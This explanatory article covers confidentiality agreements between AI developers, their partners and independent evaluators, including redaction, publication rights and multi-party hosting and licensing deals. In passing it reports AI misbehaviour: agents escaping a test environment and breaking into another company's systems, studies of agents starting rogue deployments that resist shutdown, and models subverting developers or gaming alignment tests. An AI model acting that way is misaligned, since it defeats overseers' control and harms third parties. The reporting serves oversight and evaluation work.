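# Confidentiality agreements between AI developers and the access of independent evaluators

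## Evaluators, partners and confidential information

Independent evaluators of artificial intelligence test AI systems and check developers' safety claims from outside the company that built the systems. Much of what they want to examine is not public, so they usually work under confidentiality agreements, which are contracts or clauses in contracts that limit who may receive information and how they may use it. Lawyers and companies mostly call these non-disclosure agreements, or NDAs. If one company trains a system, runs it on its own computers and sells it itself, a single agreement between that company and the evaluator can settle what the evaluator sees. But several parties may be involved in one system. The developer may have already promised to keep a cloud company's or a government's information secret, and a later agreement with the evaluator does not cancel that promise.

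Bodies that review intelligence services have faced a similar difficulty for decades, because the services hold a lot of information from foreign partners.

### Who evaluates frontier AI

Most of this work concerns "frontier" AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper distinguishes evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or a company, from verification, which means confirming a particular claim, such as one about how much computing power a training run used. An evaluator, in the broad sense, is any outside person or body that does either. An auditor is an evaluator who checks against a stated standard.

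Some evaluators are nonprofits. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free use of their models. Other evaluators are commercial firms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting company Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such capacity over five years. Governments also run their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit these two with finding safety problems before models were released, which developers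 then fixed.

Many of these organisations may have access to the same model. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI listed its outside testers as the British and American institutes, METR, and two smaller organisations, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI added that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates.

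Developers have mostly given evaluators access by choice. Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that they typically worked under one-off confidential contracts that regulators and the public usually could not read. Laws in New York City, California and the European Union require some audits or assessments of AI systems, but evaluators' rights come largely from the agreements developers sign.

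### What an evaluator needs to see

An evaluator with "black-box" access to a model can send it requests and read the answers, as a customer would. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only this kind of access. "White-box" access lets an evaluator examine the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine its responses) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer).

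How much the deeper access helps depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see of the model under test. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals. For catching a developer who reported the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive. For detecting lies by large language models, the first layer of internal access helped and deeper layers added little. Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which rival teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The team with the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only send queries did not.

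These experiments cover only part of an evaluator's job, because the model is one component of a working system. The system also includes safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that flag misbehaviour, and logs of what users asked and what the model did. An evaluator who wants to know why a model behaves as it does will ask about its training data and methods, and one who doubts a published safety claim will ask for the internal test results behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's list of what it gives its newest group of outside assessors: saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and conversations with the researchers and engineers responsible.

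Conversations with a developer's employees matter because evaluators cannot request documents they do not know exist. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees show outside researchers their blind spots. This is part of the case for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access close to that of employees.

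Internal documents can also bear directly on an evaluator's conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

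The developer may not have all the material an evaluator needs. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from software, computing hardware and company governance acting together, so evaluators should examine the whole organisation. If a second company owns the hardware and a third party supplied some of the data, examining the developer alone would miss part of the system.

### Agreements, trade secrets and shared models

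Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that even people with black-box access, who can only query a model, can infer how it is built, extract pieces of its training data, or use its answers to train an imitation.

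A confidentiality agreement is a contract that manages such risks. It typically specifies what information it covers, what the recipient may use the information for, how long the duty of confidentiality lasts, and with whom the recipient may share the information. These people, called authorised recipients, may receive the information without further consent. They usually include the recipient's employees and lawyers, but they include an outside safety evaluator only if the parties thought to add one when drafting the contract.

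A trade secret is a narrower category, and its protection comes from law. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which sets a common minimum for national laws, information qualifies if people in the relevant field do not generally know it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The last condition makes companies cautious, because a developer that shows its training methods to someone who has not promised to keep them secret may lose the protection. A contract binds only its parties, but under trade secret law an outsider who acquires a secret knowing that someone broke a promise by disclosing it can also be liable. An evaluator therefore takes on its own legal risk if it accepts a partner's documents that the developer had promised not to share.

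Much confidential material is not a trade secret. An NDA can cover an internal incident report even if the report has no commercial value to a rival, and criminal law protects a ministry's classified files.

"Model-sharing contract" has no fixed legal meaning. Here it means any contract by which one party lets another hold, host, run or modify its model. Such a contract may specify where the weights are stored, who may inspect them, who owns the changes and who keeps the logs, and it nearly always contains a confidentiality clause. The result is often a jointly developed system, meaning one whose weights, data, safeguards or records come from, or are held by, more than one party. A system can meet this definition without a formal joint venture or shared research, for example when another company stores the only copy of the usage logs.

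### Developer A, cloud company B, ministry C and evaluator E

In a hypothetical case, developer A trains a large language model. Cloud company B hosts it in its data centres and helps adapt it for ministry C, which supplies secret data for the adaptation and uses the adapted model in its own work. Evaluator E has an agreement with A only. B and C are A's partners, meaning parties that share information, models or infrastructure with the developer under review.

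Suppose E wants to know whether the adapted model still refuses the dangerous requests that A's original model refused. E has reason to check, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. A can show E the original model and its own test results straight away. To judge the adapted model, E would also want B's record of the adaptation, some idea of what was in C's data, and logs of how the model has behaved in use.

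Existing proposals for auditing do not fit this case well. Brundage and colleagues direct their scheme at developers, defined as companies that train frontier models or significantly extend them. They exclude companies that only deploy or integrate other people's systems, and they would not count a company as a developer merely because it hosts a service on which customers do their own further training. They reason, sensibly, that improvements made early in the supply chain benefit everyone who later builds on the model. B might or might not count as a developer under their definition, depending on how much it helped.

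### Whose secret is it?

When A tells E that something is confidential, the word can describe three quite different situations.

The information may be A's own, such as its training methods, unreleased models or the minutes of its safety committee. A can disclose it whenever it likes, on any terms E will accept. If E does not get the information, that is because A decided not to share it, and pressure from the public, customers or a regulator might change that decision.

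A may instead hold information that belongs to a partner. For example, B may have sent A a technical report on the adaptation, and C may have given A a sample of its data for testing. A has copies and could show them to E, but it has promised not to. B and C are the originators, meaning the parties that first supplied the information. E needs their consent, a place on the list of authorised recipients, or a law that overrides the promise. Without one of these, A cannot lawfully share the information, even if it wants to help.

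There is also information that A has never had. B's server logs may never have left B's data centres, and C's records of what its officials asked the model may sit on a closed government network. The agreement between A and E cannot give E access to these records, because A has no copies. E would need an agreement with B or C directly, or some legal power over them. E may not even know that the records exist, since contracts often make the business relationship itself confidential. Evaluators also keep such relationships confidential, and METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its own work. When METR works with a developer on a non-public model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer it is, and they use codenames.

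E may be unable to tell the three cases apart. A developer that doesn't want to share its own test results could blame a partner's NDA, and E, who has not read the NDA, would have trouble disputing that. So whenever a developer refuses to share information, an evaluator has good reason to ask whose information it is and whether the developer has a copy.

The categories can also overlap inside the model. If A and B used C's data to adapt the weights, those weights are in a sense both A's product and a store of C's secrets. Research on extracting training data suggests that A might expose fragments of C's data by letting E query the adapted model. C could then object to black-box testing, which A would ordinarily regard as the least intrusive kind.

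### Access and the publication right

Access is permission to see something, and the publication right is permission to tell others what one saw or concluded. A party can grant either without the other.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR wide access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and then restricted what METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had taken place, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore had to take a good part of METR's reasoning on trust.

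Conversely, B might refuse E's request for the server logs but ask for no say over E's report. E could then publish all its findings, but it would have no information about the logs. METR's tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek come fairly close to this, since METR ran and published them without any company's involvement, although nothing indicates that DeepSeek refused it inside access. Real refusals tend to combine limits on access with limits on publication. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

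An evaluator without access lacks the information it needs, and freedom to publish does not make up for that. If the evaluator has access but no right to publish, the public remains uninformed, though a compromise may be possible. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version.

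An evaluator needs more permissions when a developer's partners also have confidential information at stake. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company first gave METR access to its internal models and other non-public information, and later approved what METR could disclose. This procedure works when the information belongs to the company giving permission. In the invented case, E may need both access and a publication right from each of A, B and C. That makes six permissions, and the agreement with A can supply only two of them.

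### The third-party rule

Under the third-party rule, also called originator control, an intelligence service may pass on information it received from a foreign partner only if that partner consents. The partner therefore still controls who else sees the information.

The comparison with AI is close in one respect. If A is an intelligence service, B or C is a foreign service, and E is an overseer (a body that reviews intelligence services), the same question arises of whether showing the material to the reviewer counts as passing it on. States have had to answer this question and have done so differently, so there is a record of what happened when overseers were given access and when they were not. AI evaluation is too new to have much of a record. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

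The comparison needs care for two reasons. First, many overseers have a statutory access right, meaning that the law lets them see information whether or not its holder agrees, whereas E has only a contract, and only with A. Second, the third-party rule concerns information that a service has already received, so it corresponds to the partners' secrets that A holds, such as B's technical report and C's sample of data. It offers much less guidance on the logs that never left B's data centres, because an overseer in one country ordinarily has no power to open the files of a foreign service.

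## What developers let evaluators see and publish

An agreement between one developer and one evaluator is the simplest case, because nearly all the secrets at stake belong to the developer. These agreements changed quickly in 2026. Evaluators gained much deeper access, and developers largely gave up the power to block reports, though they could still remove evidence from them.

### Reviews that a developer could veto

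Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models pose little danger, and it has asked METR to review several of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. Still, evaluators who know that a developer can stop publication may soften a draft before they send it, and nobody outside would notice.

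METR did publish some severe criticism. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. It found that a survey of Anthropic's staff had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR published reviews of both the original text and Anthropic's planned revision, and recommended that readers use the first.

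These reviews told readers less about whether the secrecy was justified. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. For a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). The public still had to rely on METR's view of the missing passages.

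### The pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR tried a broader assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning steps a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

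METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four. METR had editorial control of the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some of its reports for approval.

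METR also reports that any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the disclosure of some non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot know whether another joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. The option to leave makes it easier to persuade companies to take part, but the published results may come from the companies with the least to hide.

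The companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgment was subjective, and that companies removed several interesting supporting details without any note in the report. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it avoided inviting comparisons between companies and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

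METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR did not think any redacted information was important to this conclusion. Readers who trust METR's judgment have fairly good grounds to accept the conclusion, but they cannot check how METR judged which redacted information was important.

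### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The terms the companies later announced at least partly fit this account, because both companies kept a role in redaction.

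On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's conditions for independence are that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's account of the pilot suggests that these conditions are not sufficient, because an evaluator with no financial tie may still hold back so that the company invites it again.

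OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Goodfire is an interpretability company, meaning it studies what happens inside AI models, and Transluce is a research laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length.

Apollo is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training gave OpenAI's models any incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether strong tests can make them do so. It will also examine whether the models have tried this during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. For the first stage OpenAI is to provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers who can explain them.

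Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If they disagree about the reason for a redaction, Apollo can still tell readers how it affects the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

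A stricter rule applies to conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's remark can therefore lead Apollo to a problem, but Apollo can't publish the remark on its own as evidence. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a useful protection because readers learn that OpenAI chose to leave a gap in the evidence.

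The other agreements differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two have also agreed in principle on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work resembles contract work for OpenAI. He welcomes the programme but argues that it does not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

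| Arrangement | Scope | Review before publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report | Internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto the review | Anthropic could redact any part, and redacted nothing |
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models, raw chains of thought, information on capabilities, use and monitoring | Companies saw a draft a week ahead but could not block it | Each company could redact its own non-public information; METR noted only what it thought highly relevant |
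| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Internal tools and data, interviews with staff | No veto over METR's risk analysis under the October terms | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems, staff | OpenAI must attest to facts from staff conversations that Apollo cannot establish itself | OpenAI may request it, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

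### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest example so far of deep access combined with heavy redaction. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use.

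METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising. On METR's main measure, an index that combines scores from many tests, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

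The estimate depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other developers' models. Readers would want to see the internal evidence to decide between such explanations.

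METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, and it could also report whether its findings depended significantly on the redactions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says this table and the notes in its text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is more information than readers of the pilot report received. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

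METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. This makes the loss to readers considerably worse, because an equally honest and competent analyst might reach a different estimate from the same evidence, and the redactions prevent anyone outside from trying. If the hidden evidence had all pointed in one direction, a reader who trusted METR to be honest and competent would have lost little.

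The access was still valuable because it let METR suggest a correction that nobody could have made from the public version alone. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

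### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

METR has seen the redacted evidence, but Anthropic decides whether anyone else may see it. Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, therefore wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company a week to supply the complete text or explain each redaction.

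Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White gave this reason for the redactions as a whole and did not address them individually. White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

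Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked to receive a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence.

This is a strong reply to White's reason. Publishing the evidence would let every rival read it, while a confidential copy would help a rival only if somebody on the committee leaked it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but White did not mention that risk in the letter. In the second letter, Byrne asked politely for the document and did not invoke any legal power to obtain it.

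### Reasons for secrecy and the replies to them

Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an employee may speak less openly to an evaluator while a colleague listens, and a ban on parallel work would divide a small supply of experts among competing companies. METR has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban probably applies to individual staff rather than whole organisations. Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR, for example, uses codenames for non-public models.

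The argument that disclosure would accelerate other developers concerns both competition and safety. Amodei has called for companies to slow frontier development, and if the redacted evidence shows how to make AI research faster, publishing it could work against that aim. But Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. The company's argument is more convincing for methods that a rival could copy than for measurements, such as the results of a staff survey, from which a rival may learn that something works but not how to do it.

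Developers also have a financial interest in what evaluators publish. Reuters notes that the AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market flotations, and a finding about how quickly a company is improving, or how badly its safeguards work, could affect what investors will pay. Since investors would have a strong interest in knowing such facts, this gives developers more reason to control the timing of a disclosure than to withhold it for good.

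A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what evaluators need to judge risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. The overlap was unusually large in METR's November study, because a rival laboratory would want evidence about how AI speeds up research. The overlap should be smaller in a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so an evaluator could probably publish more of the evidence.

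*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more basic objection to secrecy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on the test. Cotra thinks that relying on experts' opaque judgment under these conditions will not produce good safety standards.

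Financial auditors can work from confidential records partly because accountants broadly agree on how to read them. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which supports Cotra's view. Her argument does not remove the risk of misuse, though. Publishing a working method for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers even if it also helped the science, so Anthropic has a good case for keeping such material confidential.

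### Information that belongs to someone else

The published terms mainly cover what the developer permits. In the pilot, each company could redact non-public information "pertaining to them", in METR's words. METR's summary does not mention information that a company had received from a customer, a cloud provider or a government. The phrase is somewhat ambiguous, since a customer's usage logs may pertain to the company that stores them, to the customer, or to both.

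For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's text, a power broad enough to cover a partner's secrets. In its statement on redactions, METR does not distinguish a partner's information from Anthropic's own or say whether Anthropic could withhold a partner's documents from METR. Apollo, in the summary of its terms, similarly says that OpenAI may ask for the redaction of "confidential information" but does not specify whose.

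The gap may have made little difference at Anthropic, because the company justified its redactions by saying the information would be valuable to competitors, and White did not cite a promise to any other party. It would matter much more in the hypothetical case of developer A, cloud company B and ministry C. Suppose that A agreed to Apollo's terms with evaluator E. A could let E explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, but C has not agreed to this. If C's contract with A makes their relationship confidential, C could object even to a sentence saying that E had left out some of C's data. METR had only Anthropic to satisfy and still struggled to describe some of the redactions without revealing their content.

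## When one AI system is divided among several companies

In the evaluations described so far, most of the evidence belonged to the company that gave the evaluators access. But large developers rent computers from cloud companies that also invest in them, license their models to firms that build other products, and buy data from contractors. Under each of these deals, one company holds another's confidential information.

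Companies usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start negotiating, and the main contract then repeats or widens it. The recipient may normally use the information only for the purposes of the deal, so developer A could breach its contract with cloud company B by showing evaluator E a document containing B's information, even if E promises to keep it confidential.

Definitions of confidential information tend to be broad. A contract that Anthropic uses with schools covers information "identified as confidential, proprietary, or similar", along with unmarked information whose sensitive nature a party would reasonably understand. This is a customer contract, not a deal between a developer and a cloud company, but commercial agreements often use the same two-part test. The part about unmarked information probably restricts evaluators more. If an engineer at B emails A about a faulty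 safety filter and doesn't mark the email confidential, A still has to assume it is. The schools contract also forbids customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" or to help anyone else try. A school that invited an outsider to probe the model's safeguards would have to ask whether probing counts as reverse engineering.

### What the contracts contain

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published an unusually detailed account of these deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The agency's technical staff used a legal power to demand contracts and internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company and Anthropic. The companies supplied information only up to September 2024, and the staff were more interested in competition than safety.

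Information moved in both directions between cloud companies and AI developers. Cloud companies received models and descriptions of how developers build and test them. One cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. At least one contract required the developer to supply financial and performance data. Developers sought training data from the cloud companies' products, and the partners worked together on confidential chip designs. At least one deal let employees of one company join teams at the other and spend most of their time there. One company called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. Commercial partners therefore had something close to employee-level access at least two years before Anthropic offered it to METR.

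When companies share so much information, it can be hard to tell which of them a given secret belongs to. Suppose an engineer from B, working inside A, finds a flaw in A's training method and writes it up for B. The method belongs to A, but the write-up may belong to B, and the contract may treat whatever the two develop together as joint property. A might then need B's consent to show E a description of the flaw in A's own method.

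The FTC staff could read the contracts but could not publish everything in them. They combined or anonymised the companies' confidential information and blacked out many names and quotations. Readers often learn that "at least one" partnership contained a certain term, but not which partnership.

### Cloud hosting with investment

Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. Anthropic puts Amazon's latest investment at $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow. Anthropic disclosed more terms with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google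 can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Terms like these cover money and control, but an evaluator cannot learn from them who may see a server log.

Amazon says its cloud division, AWS, is Anthropic's primary provider for training and for Anthropic's most critical work. So Amazon's data centres presumably store copies of Anthropic's weights, although encryption and access rules may stop Amazon's staff from reading them.

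The host also learns how people use a model. Customers can use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The FTC staff noted that a company running such a platform can see which models its customers choose and how much they use them. It may also keep records of individual requests and blocked accounts. If an evaluator wanted to know how often people had tried to misuse Claude in the past year, Anthropic could answer for its own service, but a complete answer might need records from the three other companies, each with its own confidentiality promises to customers.

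### Model licensing

A licence lets one company use another's model or methods, often inside its own products. Microsoft (2026) announced the latest terms of its agreement with OpenAI on 27 April. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property in models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now serve all its products through any cloud provider, so more companies may hold records of how people use those products.

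Under the companies' previous terms, from October 2025, Microsoft was to keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research through 2030, or until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), if that came sooner. OpenAI defined this research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and included models meant only for internal use. According to PPC Land, the category excluded model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft had separate rights to these.

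Microsoft's April announcement does not mention research, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the October terms still apply. The end date in those terms depended on the definition of AGI, which had already changed. Willison, who has compared successive versions of the wording, notes that documents once set the threshold at about $100 billion in profits, and that the companies later left the decision to a panel.

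These terms would affect evaluators differently depending on which company had admitted them. OpenAI can show its methods to METR or Apollo because it originated them. An evaluator invited by Microsoft to examine a product built on an OpenAI model would be in a weaker position, because although Microsoft may have descriptions of how the model was trained, the secrets are OpenAI's and Microsoft has presumably promised to protect them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, claimed in a 2023 remark quoted by FTC staff that "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data" to continue if OpenAI disappeared, but that ability would not entitle Microsoft to show OpenAI's methods to an evaluator.

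In Apple's deal with Google, the company that receives the model does more of the work. The two announced in January 2026 that Apple's next foundation models would build on Google's Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would keep running on Apple's devices and private cloud. This suggests that Google has the original model's training records, while Apple has the adapted version and any usage records it can keep under its privacy rules. The companies did not announce which of them could show an evaluator safety tests of the adapted version.

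### Joint adaptation, data and safety filters

When two companies adapt a model together, neither may have a complete record. The FTC staff describe a document in which a company wanted senior engineers and data scientists to work with its partner on training and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In such a project, one company might choose the examples, the other might run the training, and a customer might supply private data. An evaluator would have to combine records from all three to find out which step weakened a safeguard.

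Evaluators can easily overlook data suppliers, which may never hold the model. Developers often hire contractors whose workers rank a model's answers, then use the rankings to teach the model what people prefer. The developer receives the rankings, but the contractor may keep its instructions to workers and its notes on disputed cases. Publishers and data brokers also supply training material under their own terms.

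Safety filters may also come from another company. Microsoft has advertised that customers of its Azure cloud can run the same models that OpenAI offers, with content filtering included. An evaluator given access by OpenAI could study the model thoroughly and still not know what the Azure filter blocks or how often it fails.

Contracts vary, so the table gives likely holders only.

| Contract | Weights | Logs of use | Tuning data | Incident records |
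|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting with investment | Developer, with copies on the host's computers | Developer and host, each for its own service | Developer, often stored with the host | Developer and host, each for its own systems |
| Model licensing | Developer, and the licensee if it may keep a copy | Licensee, for its own products | Whichever company tuned the version in question | Licensee first; developer learns what the licensee reports |
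| Joint adaptation | Host or customer, for the adapted version | Host or customer | Divided among the partners | Divided among the partners |
| Supply of data or filters | Developer or host | Developer or host; a filter supplier may log blocked requests | Developer, while the supplier may keep originals and instructions to workers | Filter supplier, for failures of the filter |

### Five items out of twelve

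A hypothetical case with developer A, cloud company B, ministry C and evaluator E can show how much evidence these divisions might keep from E. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real contract. In this case, a full assessment of the system needs twelve items of evidence, which is a reasonable amount to request. The Decoder reports that METR would want to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to investigate an incident thoroughly.

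| Item of evidence | Held by | Can A show it to E? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights of the original model | A | Yes |
| 2. Training records of the original model | A | Yes |
| 3. Safety tests of the original model | A | Yes |
| 4. Code of the original model's safeguards | A | Yes |
| 5. Interview notes from the original model's engineers | A | Yes |
| 6. B's technical report on the adaptation | A and B | Only if B consents |
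| 7. B's report on a filter failure | A and B | Only if B consents |
| 8. Sample of C's tuning data | A and C | Only if C consents |
| 9. Weights of the adapted model | B | No, A has no copy |
| 10. Server logs | B | No, A has no copy |
| 11. Settings of B's safety filter | B | No, A has no copy |
| 12. C's own records of how officials use the model | C | No, A has no copy |

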